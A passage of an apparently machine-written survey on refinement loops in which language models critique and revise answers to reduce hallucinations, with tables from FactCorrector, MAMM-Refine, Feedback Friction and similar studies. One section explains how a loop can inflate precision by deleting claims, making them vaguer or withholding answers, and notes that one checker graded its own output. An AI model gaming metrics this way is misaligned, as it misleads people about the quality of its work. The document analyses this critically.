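| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Granite-4.0-small | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −0.49 | 0.00 |

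On VELI5, three of the four models did about as well from memory as with FactCorrector. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen similar Reddit posts in training. The search made a large difference for biographies, which contain many facts that rarely appear in training data, like the birthdays discussed earlier. The history answers were already more than 89% precise on average, so there was little to correct, and gpt-oss-120b made them much worse when it revised them from memory.

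CRITIC's 2023 ablation suggested that self-correction without search hardly works. These newer results show that a model can now correct many errors about widely discussed topics from memory, but still needs outside evidence for obscure facts.

The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look because the same checker, running on the same language model, served as both critic and grader. FactCorrector keeps a rewrite only if this checker gives it a higher score, so it can hardly end below zero. The memory-only method had no such protection. The choice of grader also affects the scores. Before any correction, Llama-3.3-70B rated the 200 VELI5 answers 78% precise, while gpt-oss-120b rated them 62%.

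Two other tests measured whether correction damaged true claims. In one, the correctors received 100 single claims, all true, along with conflicting evidence, and a separate model judged whether each output kept the original meaning. FactCorrector preserved the meaning in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 30% when the models corrected from memory.

In the other test, people examined 30 corrected answers, which had started with an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. FactCorrector properly corrected 67.4% of the false claims (about 1.6 per answer) but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones (about 1.2 per answer). If the false claims it left undercorrected stayed in the text and all other failures dropped out of it, the share of claims that are true would rise from 66% to about 87%, while the number of true claims per answer would fall slightly,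 from 4.4 to 4.2.

Training a small model can greatly reduce the compute needed to check claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained one on VELI5 corrections to correct an answer in a single call. Its relative gains in precision on VELI5 ranged from 0.08 to 0.25, lower than FactCorrector's with all four models. Min and colleagues used their four critics' combined marks to train small models to detect errors in maths solutions. On one benchmark, training raised the F1 of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 9.9 to 63.6, above the 55.1 of QwQ-32B, one of the critics it learned from. Training also made the model more likely to mark parts of correct solutions as wrong.

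### Different models or copies of one model

FactCorrector uses one elaborate critic. The most informative experiment with several critics on long text is still *MAMM-Refine* (2025). Wan and colleagues gave each job (checking, criticising and rewriting) to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two copies of one model, or one copy of each. They refined summaries of interviews, meetings and chats, plus 100 long answers with source documents. MiniCheck, a separate trained model, scored how well the sources supported each text.

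| Who does the work | Interviews | Meetings | Chats | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original text) | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o rewrites, with no checking or critique | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 | – |
| GPT-4o does all three jobs | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Claude checks and criticises, GPT-4o rewrites | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o do all three jobs | 79.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
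| GPT-4o and Claude check, two Claudes criticise, two GPT-4os rewrite | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

A bare request to rewrite was enough in the toxicity experiments, but here it made the meeting and chat summaries worse. Adding a critique from GPT-4o improved all three kinds of summary. A general change of tone may remove toxic wording, but fixing an unsupported date requires finding it first.

The mixed team had the highest score in every column, leading two copies of GPT-4o by 0.4 to 2.9 points. None of its leads over the other three-role versions was statistically significant on this measure. A single GPT-4o in all three roles achieved most of the improvement.

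When each job was tested separately, a second, different model helped mainly by catching errors that the first had missed. On the meeting summaries, the mixed pair identified unsupported sentences with 80.2% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences. Two copies of one model reached at most 76.1%, and Claude alone reached 77.7%. The mixed pair was also best on the interviews, by a smaller margin. But two copies of GPT-4o wrote slightly better critiques than the mixed pair, and GPT-4o rewrote better alone than with Claude. The mixed pair also passed about 29% of the sentences that people had marked as unsupported, so those sentences never received a critique.

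*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini 2.5 models and fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). These were among the best pairs of each type, but even the weakest mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, more than the strongest Claude pair.

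However, the mixed pair didn't clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where that comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer, in which case the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews is weak evidence that diversity helps. The smallest Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work, even though it was just as different from Claude.

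The type of text also seemed to matter. On tutorials, each of the six versions with a different reviewer had a higher F1 than any of the four in which Claude reviewed itself. On code, a fresh session of Claude did best. These comparisons are tentative because the program may have missed some errors that Claude found. The texts were in Korean and the program matched comments to errors partly by Korean keywords, but many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song tested only whether the reviewers detected errors, not whether their comments led to better rewrites.

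Different models also raise false alarms of their own. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from gaps or biases in their knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. In a refinement loop, such a comment could make the generator delete a correct statement about something too new or obscure for the critic to recognize.

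Copies of one model may still help when each has a narrower job. Freeman and colleagues gave four analytical tasks to four GPT-5 agents and compared the result with one agent doing all four. GPT-5, also used as the judge, picked the four agents' result in 80 of 100 runs. When the researchers instead added structured data about the equipment to a different task, it picked the result with the added data in all 100. Because GPT-5 was judging its own output and the tasks differed, the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the view that extra information helps more than extra roles.

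### Checking against a patient's record

Medical summaries are easier to check than answers to open questions because the evidence is already in the patient's record. Recent systems use this to replace some model critics with other tools. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), the detector is MedCat, a program that links medical terms in the record and the summary to standard vocabularies. If a summary mentions a negative leg ultrasound that isn't in the record, the detector flags it and the generator revises the summary. The cycle repeats until no flags remain or the system reaches its limit.

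*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker for hospital discharge summaries. The checker also works claim by claim, uses no language model, and could flag a wrong laboratory value before a doctor signs the summary. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses separate stages for selecting source text, drafting, checking and correcting, so that a person can inspect each one.

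These checkers also miss some errors. A checker that matches medical terms may not catch a summary that names the right drug but gives the wrong reason for it. The record itself can also be wrong, and then a faithful summary repeats the error.

### How saying less can look like an improvement

A critic that removes every doubtful claim will raise precision even if the generator learns nothing. In the following invented example, the original answer makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, and K is 20.

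| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 14 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Four false claims corrected | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All false claims and four true ones deleted | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Only the five safest claims kept | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Names and dates made vaguer | 20 | 19 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

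Ranking by precision alone puts the two shortest answers first. Recall exposes the deletions but not the vagueness in the last row, because "in the 1970s" counts as one supported claim, just as "in March 1974" does. Detecting the lost detail requires a human rater or a list of the specific facts a good answer should contain.

Some of FactCorrector's gain in precision probably came from making fewer claims, as one would expect of a method that deletes unverified ones. On VELI5 with Mixtral, the relative gain was 0.34 for precision but only 0.09 for recall. If the corrected answers had made as many claims as before, recall should have risen about as much as precision, except where it was already near its maximum. A separate measure of how much relevant information the answers covered rose slightly, so the deletions don't seem to have left them uninformative.

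Withheld answers cause a similar problem. Huang separates three quantities:

coverage = share of questions answered

selective error = share of answered questions that are wrong

joint error = coverage × selective error

Suppose a system answers all 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and after refinement answers only 60 and gets 6 wrong. Its selective error falls from 20% to 10% and its joint error from 20% to 6%, but it gives 54 correct answers instead of 80. That may be a good trade in medicine, but probably not for someone writing a pub quiz. The choice depends on how much harm a false answer does, so a paper needs to report coverage alongside either error rate.

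The opposite mistake is to reward a model for saying little. Huang cites a test of DoLa, a method that changes how a model chooses its tokens, on open questions from TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. Much of the original model's truthfulness score apparently came from uninformative answers.

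Withholding one claim is often better than withholding the whole answer. If a source gives the place of an event but not the date, the model can give the place and say that the date is missing. Conformal factuality, another method in Huang's review, splits a draft into claims, scores how certain each one is, and removes those below a threshold chosen on labelled examples. The resulting factuality guarantee holds on average for similar requests, not for each answer, and it doesn't cover how much information remains.

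The most informative report on a refinement loop would therefore count false claims corrected, false claims deleted, true claims lost and questions left unanswered. Huang also recommends matched sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, which would show whether a critic makes the generator refuse even when the evidence is sufficient.

### Claude reviewing GPT in Microsoft's Researcher

At least one widely sold product now has one company's model review a draft by another's. Researcher, a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes an option called Critique, added in March 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude reviews a draft by OpenAI's GPT before the user sees it. Microsoft's support page describes a single pass over the draft rather than a repeated loop. This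 pass aims to make the report better structured and more complete, with reputable sources and clear citations for key statements.

The option began in early access, and Microsoft (2026) planned its general release for July. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), Researcher uses Critique by default when the user leaves model selection on automatic.

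Microsoft's evidence is a score on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. The tasks come from real requests to Perplexity, a rival search company, and graders follow rubrics based on expert knowledge (*DRACO*, 2026). In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog, gauravanand (2026) reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the DRACO paper. These figures imply scores of roughly 57 and 50. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 3 to 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

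This headline comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Claude's review, because the two products also differ in their drafting model, search tools and prompts. It also doesn't measure hallucination directly, because the total score combines factual accuracy with breadth and depth of analysis and presentation quality. A reviewer that only filled gaps in the draft could raise the total without removing any false claims. To measure the reviewer's contribution, Microsoft could grade the same GPT drafts without review, after review by GPT and after review by Claude, and count the false claims in each version.

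## Why refinement loops stall or make answers worse

Every round of refinement corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong. Accuracy stalls when the two effects cancel out, and falls when a round ruins more answers than it corrects. Either can happen even if the critics find many real errors.

### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a share a of a generator's answers is right. If one round repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, the new share of right answers is

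a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

If f and b stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the break-even level from the CoVe example:

final accuracy = f / (f + b)

The table follows two invented loops that start at 73%, about where Llama-70b started on TriviaQA in the N-Critics experiment.

| f | b | Start | After one round | After three rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.730 | 0.776 | 0.832 | 0.893 |
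| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.730 | 0.721 | 0.706 | 0.667 |

The second loop repairs wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones. It still loses accuracy, because it has 2.7 times as many right answers to spoil. A round helps only if

f / b > a / (1 − a)

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose using this condition to decide whether to run another round. The condition becomes much stricter as models improve. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that the right-hand side is 3 for a model that starts at 75% accuracy and 19 for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, a loop that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong loses accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

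Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often open models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones when they revised without outside information. Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions each repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The larger model spoiled 5.4% of its right answers, and the smaller one 19.1%. Yet revision lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised the smaller one's by 25.5, because the larger model started with 89% of its answers right and the smaller one with 17%. That 17% is very low for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, so part of its gain may be recovery from a poor first prompt. Across 82 combinations of model and test, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39.

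The same net gain can come from different rates of repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones. The N-Critics gain of 4.9 points on TriviaQA could have come from a loop that repaired 25% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.5% of the right ones, or from one that repaired 50% and spoiled about 12%. The second loop would be much riskier to use with a generator that already answers 90% of questions correctly.

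### When the rates change

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, published the same mathematical model in different notation. They estimated f and b from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Their predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight language models and eight datasets. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still settled at the same value, as the formula predicts.

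The assumption that f and b stay constant is weak. Suppose half of the wrong answers are easy, with a 50% chance of repair in each round, and the other half are impossible to repair. Then f is 0.25 in the first round. Each round removes some of the easy cases, so f falls to 0.17 in the second round and 0.10 in the third, even though the generator is no worse at repairing any particular answer. The loop therefore stalls at a lower accuracy than predicted from its first round.

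The damage rate can change too. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became less able to recognise right answers the longer those answers stayed in the loop, although the loop still fixed more answers than it broke. How soon the correction rate stops rising also depends on the model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while the rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude kept rising through the third round, to 68% and 61%. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to fix on a second look than a wrong approach. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

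The rates also depend on how hard the questions are. Reitich tried to predict the effect of a second model's help on arithmetic problems of varying difficulty. When the mix of difficulties changed, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the error to 3.8 points. A developer who measures f and b on easy questions therefore can't assume that the loop will help on hard ones.

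### Failing to recognise a wrong answer

Much of the early optimism about self-correction rested on experiments that used the reference answer to decide when to stop. The program left an answer alone once it was right, so revision could not make a right answer wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reran such experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first using the reference answer to decide when to stop and then without it. Each model had at most two rounds of review and revision.

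| Model and test | One answer | Loop stops at the right answer | Model decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the reference answer and fell without it. Even so, a model needs little skill to achieve the gains in the middle column on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that picked a new option at random whenever the program rejected its answer would correct half of its wrong answers within two attempts. Random guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

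Reitich used the published totals to work out how GPT-4's answers to the maths problems changed. After one round, its score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. With the reference answer as a guide, it corrected four of the nine and spoiled none. GPT-4 could therefore correct some errors, but without that guide it lost more right answers than it gained.

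Huang and colleagues also traced some apparent gains from self-correction to a weak first prompt. In a task where the model had to write a sentence including many given concepts, the critique prompt contained clearer instructions than the first prompt. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the clearer instructions in the first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

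These results are dated, since the models are from 2023, but they still explain why a refinement loop can look good on a benchmark and fail in use.

Some rewriting works without a correct diagnosis. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), when models successfully avoided a stereotype, they correctly identified it at most 67% of the time. This fits the earlier results on toxicity, but correcting a false date does require a correct diagnosis.

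### Models and people revising the same answers

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compared how models and people revise answers. Both answered a question, then looked at an earlier answer and either kept or changed it. In one task, they rated the sentiment of film reviews from 1 to 10. In another, MalAlgoQA, they chose which of four explanations best matched a given answer to a maths question.

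| Who revised their own answers | Error in film ratings, before → after (lower is better) | MalAlgoQA accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% |

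People improved on both tasks, while all five models became worse at rating films. But people's first film ratings were the least accurate, and even their revised ratings were less accurate than the first ratings of four of the models. Some of people's improvement may reflect careless first answers, since the participants were non-expert crowdworkers.

As a control, the researchers had each model answer again without seeing its first answer. Over ten runs, revision produced significantly worse film ratings than a fresh answer for every model. On MalAlgoQA, revision made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's accuracy. On a third task, about the order of events, Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8%. The paper's table marks this gain as significant, although its text reports no significant gain in any setting.

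Some of the damage came from the wording of the prompt, which told the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. With a neutral prompt, which told the model to change the answer only if it found a specific error, the model made far fewer revisions. Its results on the film ratings still got worse, but by less.

People also improved answers from nearly every other source. Models mostly made one another's film ratings worse. They improved people's ratings, but Tao and colleagues attribute this to people's weaker initial ratings, because moving a poor rating towards a model's usual rating tends to reduce its error. On MalAlgoQA, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved answers from most sources.

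The models had some ability to detect their mistakes. On MalAlgoQA, they changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but often to another wrong answer. Each model was then told whether its answer was right, but not which option was correct. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Mistral-Large and Llama about 17% each. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33.3%. For the weaker models, most of the benefit of this feedback came from not changing right answers.

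Two later models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points when they revised their MalAlgoQA answers. These losses are small, but they are no evidence that newer models had started to benefit from revision on this task.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer by rereading its own output, because the output contains no new evidence. Their argument holds when the model lacks the relevant facts, but GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 showed that it is too strong as a general rule. More computation can help when a model has failed to use what it knows, and revision raised accuracy for many of the models in Zhang's experiments.

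### Correct feedback that fails to correct the answer

Better critics would solve the problem only if generators made good use of their comments. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with almost ideal critiques. GPT-4.1 mini commented on each wrong attempt, using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from its comments. The generator could try again up to ten times and see all its earlier attempts and the comments on them. It retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

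Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened. The researchers estimated how high each score would go if the generator used every sound comment. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. The generators included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, one of the strongest models of early 2025.

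Detailed feedback raised Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But when o4-mini examined the problems that Claude 3.7 with extended thinking never solved, it attributed most of them to Claude's failure to use good feedback: 62.8% on a broad knowledge test, 71.7% on TriviaQA, 85.7% on GPQA and all of them on AIME. People agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's classifications.

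"Failure to use feedback" may be too harsh a description of the TriviaQA results. A critic that knows the answer but is not allowed to reveal it can only give hints, and even a perfect hint may not be enough if the generator never learned the fact. The generator's task is easier in the N-Critics loop, where a critic can name "Wonderbra" and the generator can copy it. The maths results are stronger evidence that generators fail to use feedback, since the comments could explain the faulty step.

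It is still unclear why models resist feedback. Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between this resistance and the model's initial confidence, how well known the people or things in a question were, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions. Raising the temperature after each failure helped little. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but did not solve the problem.

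### Exact feedback about length and wording

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 19 much newer models. The critic was a program that checked each draft against fixed rules and listed every violation. One set of tasks required an exact number of words and certain phrases. Another required particular words in particular places, and a third combined a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. Each model had 480 tasks of each kind and up to eight revisions per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which some draft met every rule.

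| Model | Exact length | Words and positions | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

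On these tasks, the weakness has nearly disappeared in the strongest models. Their scores include tasks already solved in the first draft, so they reflect drafting as well as revision. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished almost every task.

The smaller models differed widely in how well they revised, even when they started from the same drafts. Llama 3.1 8B finished 42.5 to 77.1 points ahead of three models of similar or larger size. When feedback asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, its typical revision did not change the word count.

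The tasks concern the form of a text rather than its factual accuracy. Feedback that a paragraph is 12 words too long is certainly correct and states exactly what has to change, whereas a comment that a date looks wrong may be mistaken, so the generator has to decide whether to believe it. The results show that the best models can follow precise instructions over several rounds, but not that they can find a false claim or resist a false correction.

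### Self-preference and giving way

A generator can keep a wrong answer because it is biased toward its own output, or change a right answer because a critic marks it as wrong. The first failure lowers the share of wrong answers that get corrected (f), and the second raises the share of right answers that become wrong (b).

Tao and colleagues found that both models and people changed other annotators' answers more often than their own, and that the difference was much larger for models. Their prompts described the earlier answer as coming from "another annotator", apparently even when it was the model's own. The models therefore probably kept their own answers because they judged them correct a second time, not because the answers were labeled as theirs. Kim and colleagues' grader showed a related bias when it accepted other models' wrong answers because they matched its own.

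N-Critics used the generator as one of only two critics on short questions. The generator may miss a false answer it wrote, because whatever led it to produce the answer can also lead it to rate it as correct.

Deferring to another model can be just as harmful. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing the other's worked solution.

| Model that answered again | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before → after |
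|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after seeing Mistral's solution | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |
| Mistral, after seeing Llama 3.2's solution | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |

After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of the problems it had originally solved correctly. Mistral improved when shown Llama's solutions, but its final score was only 1.4 points above what Llama achieved alone. The prompts didn't ask either model to check the other's work, so the experiment is closer to a test of a critic that supplies a rival answer than of one that explains an error.

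Revision also made computer code worse. When Reitich gave a model 357 working programs to revise, it broke 28. When the prompt also included material from Mistral, it broke 100. The test used only working programs, so it can't show whether the extra material would have helped the model repair broken ones.

Even automatic tests can wrongly reject a correct answer. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem for which the first solution passed every public and hidden test. The correction system then generated its own tests from an unreliable reference program, and the solution failed them. *ExeCRE* estimates how reliable each reference program is before using its tests, which greatly reduced the number of correct programs sent back for repair.

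Asking a model to revise can make it change a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to yes-or-no questions and varied the wording of the request to revise. All five versions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Wording that pressed the model to switch led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

### Drafts that repeat

Many loops stall because the generator repeats an earlier draft. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 84.8% of failed runs on exact-length tasks contained a character-for-character copy of an earlier draft, as did 78.7% of those on required words and positions and 90.2% of those on combined rules. Most of these runs ended with the model repeating one draft or cycling among a few.

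Repetitive runs were also less likely to succeed in later rounds. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, the most repetitive runs had about 95% lower estimated odds of success in the next four than runs without repeats, after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

This is another reason to distrust the N-Critics stopping rule for short questions, which treats a repeated answer as finished. If a repeated draft still fails a reliable test, the program should generate a new one from the original request.

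Removing the record of earlier rounds can stop a model from repeating itself, but often only briefly. Researchers took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat themselves, kept the latest draft and its feedback, and deleted everything before them. The share of runs in which the next draft was new rose by 42.2 percentage points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM. The share that eventually succeeded rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. The prompts in the N-Critics examples already leave out earlier rounds, so deleting the history is unlikely to help there.

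*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that free-text answers tended to drift from their original meaning over repeated rounds, while multiple-choice answers tended to stay the same. More rounds did not reliably improve accuracy in either format.

### Training the generator or the critic

Most of the models in these experiments learned to answer questions, not to revise answers, so one remedy is to train them to revise. SCoRe and *S²R* (2025) both do this with reinforcement learning. SCoRe trains a model over several turns to correct itself, and *S²R* teaches both checking and correction.

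*S²R* compares two ways for a model to check its maths: solving the problem again and comparing the results, or inspecting the solution it has already written. With Llama-3.1-8B, solving again was more accurate overall (80.1% against 65.7%). On first answers, it recognised more of the right ones (87.3% against 77.3%), which helps protect them from needless changes, but inspection recognised more of the wrong ones (78.2% against 67.0%). Solving again is also close to drawing a second answer and comparing the two, so researchers should test any gain against a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

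The other option is to train the critic. RefCritic rewards a critique for correctly judging the first answer and for improving the generator's next one. The second reward addresses cases where a critic rightly rejects an answer but doesn't help the generator fix it. However, it also encourages critiques that state the solution outright, in which case calling the critic alone might use less compute. The method also needs training questions with checkable answers, and training a critic on maths won't teach it facts such as people's birthdays.

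A generator can also revise from a better description of the task instead of a critique. *Beyond Output Critique* tested this on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. With Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, because it repaired a third of its wrong answers but spoiled 45% of its right ones. In the new method, the model first lists the variables and rules of the problem and then solves it again. DeepSeek-R1 then repaired 80% of its wrong answers and spoiled 13% of its right ones, finishing at 85.7%, only one point above its accuracy without revision. Weaker models gained far more on this puzzle, with GPT-4o-mini rising from 38.8% to 87.8%.

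### Rewriting only when it is likely to help

The simplest way to lower b is to leave more drafts alone. Take the second invented loop, which repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Suppose a confidence test sends it 80% of the wrong answers but only 30% of the right ones:

a′ = 0.73 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.05) + 0.27 × 0.80 × 0.10 ≈ 0.741

The loop now gains about one point instead of losing one, even though the generator is no better at revising. The calculation assumes that the selected answers are as easy to repair or spoil as the rest, but the right answers a model is least sure of may also be the easiest to overturn.

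Zhang trained small classifiers to make this choice from the first answer, using signals such as the model's confidence and whether its answer had the right format. The results varied widely.

| Model and test | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Let the classifier choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
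| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cause and effect | – | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, cause and effect | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The classifier made a harmful loop useful in the first row, but its use meant losing a gain of almost 28 points in the last. A fair test must therefore compare selective rewriting with both simpler policies, not only with the first answers. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every model's classifier was tested on fresh examples. The method also needs labelled examples from the task.

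A program can instead undo a bad rewrite. *CyberCorrect* (2026) reports that 22.7% of corrections made the output worse when a model simply retried. Its system stops when errors no longer decline, breaks out of cycles and restores an earlier version after a bad rewrite. Together, these rules reduced the share of harmful corrections to 8.2%. They still depend on recognising which draft is worse, and removing the error detector lowered the system's score by 7.4 points, more than removing any other component.
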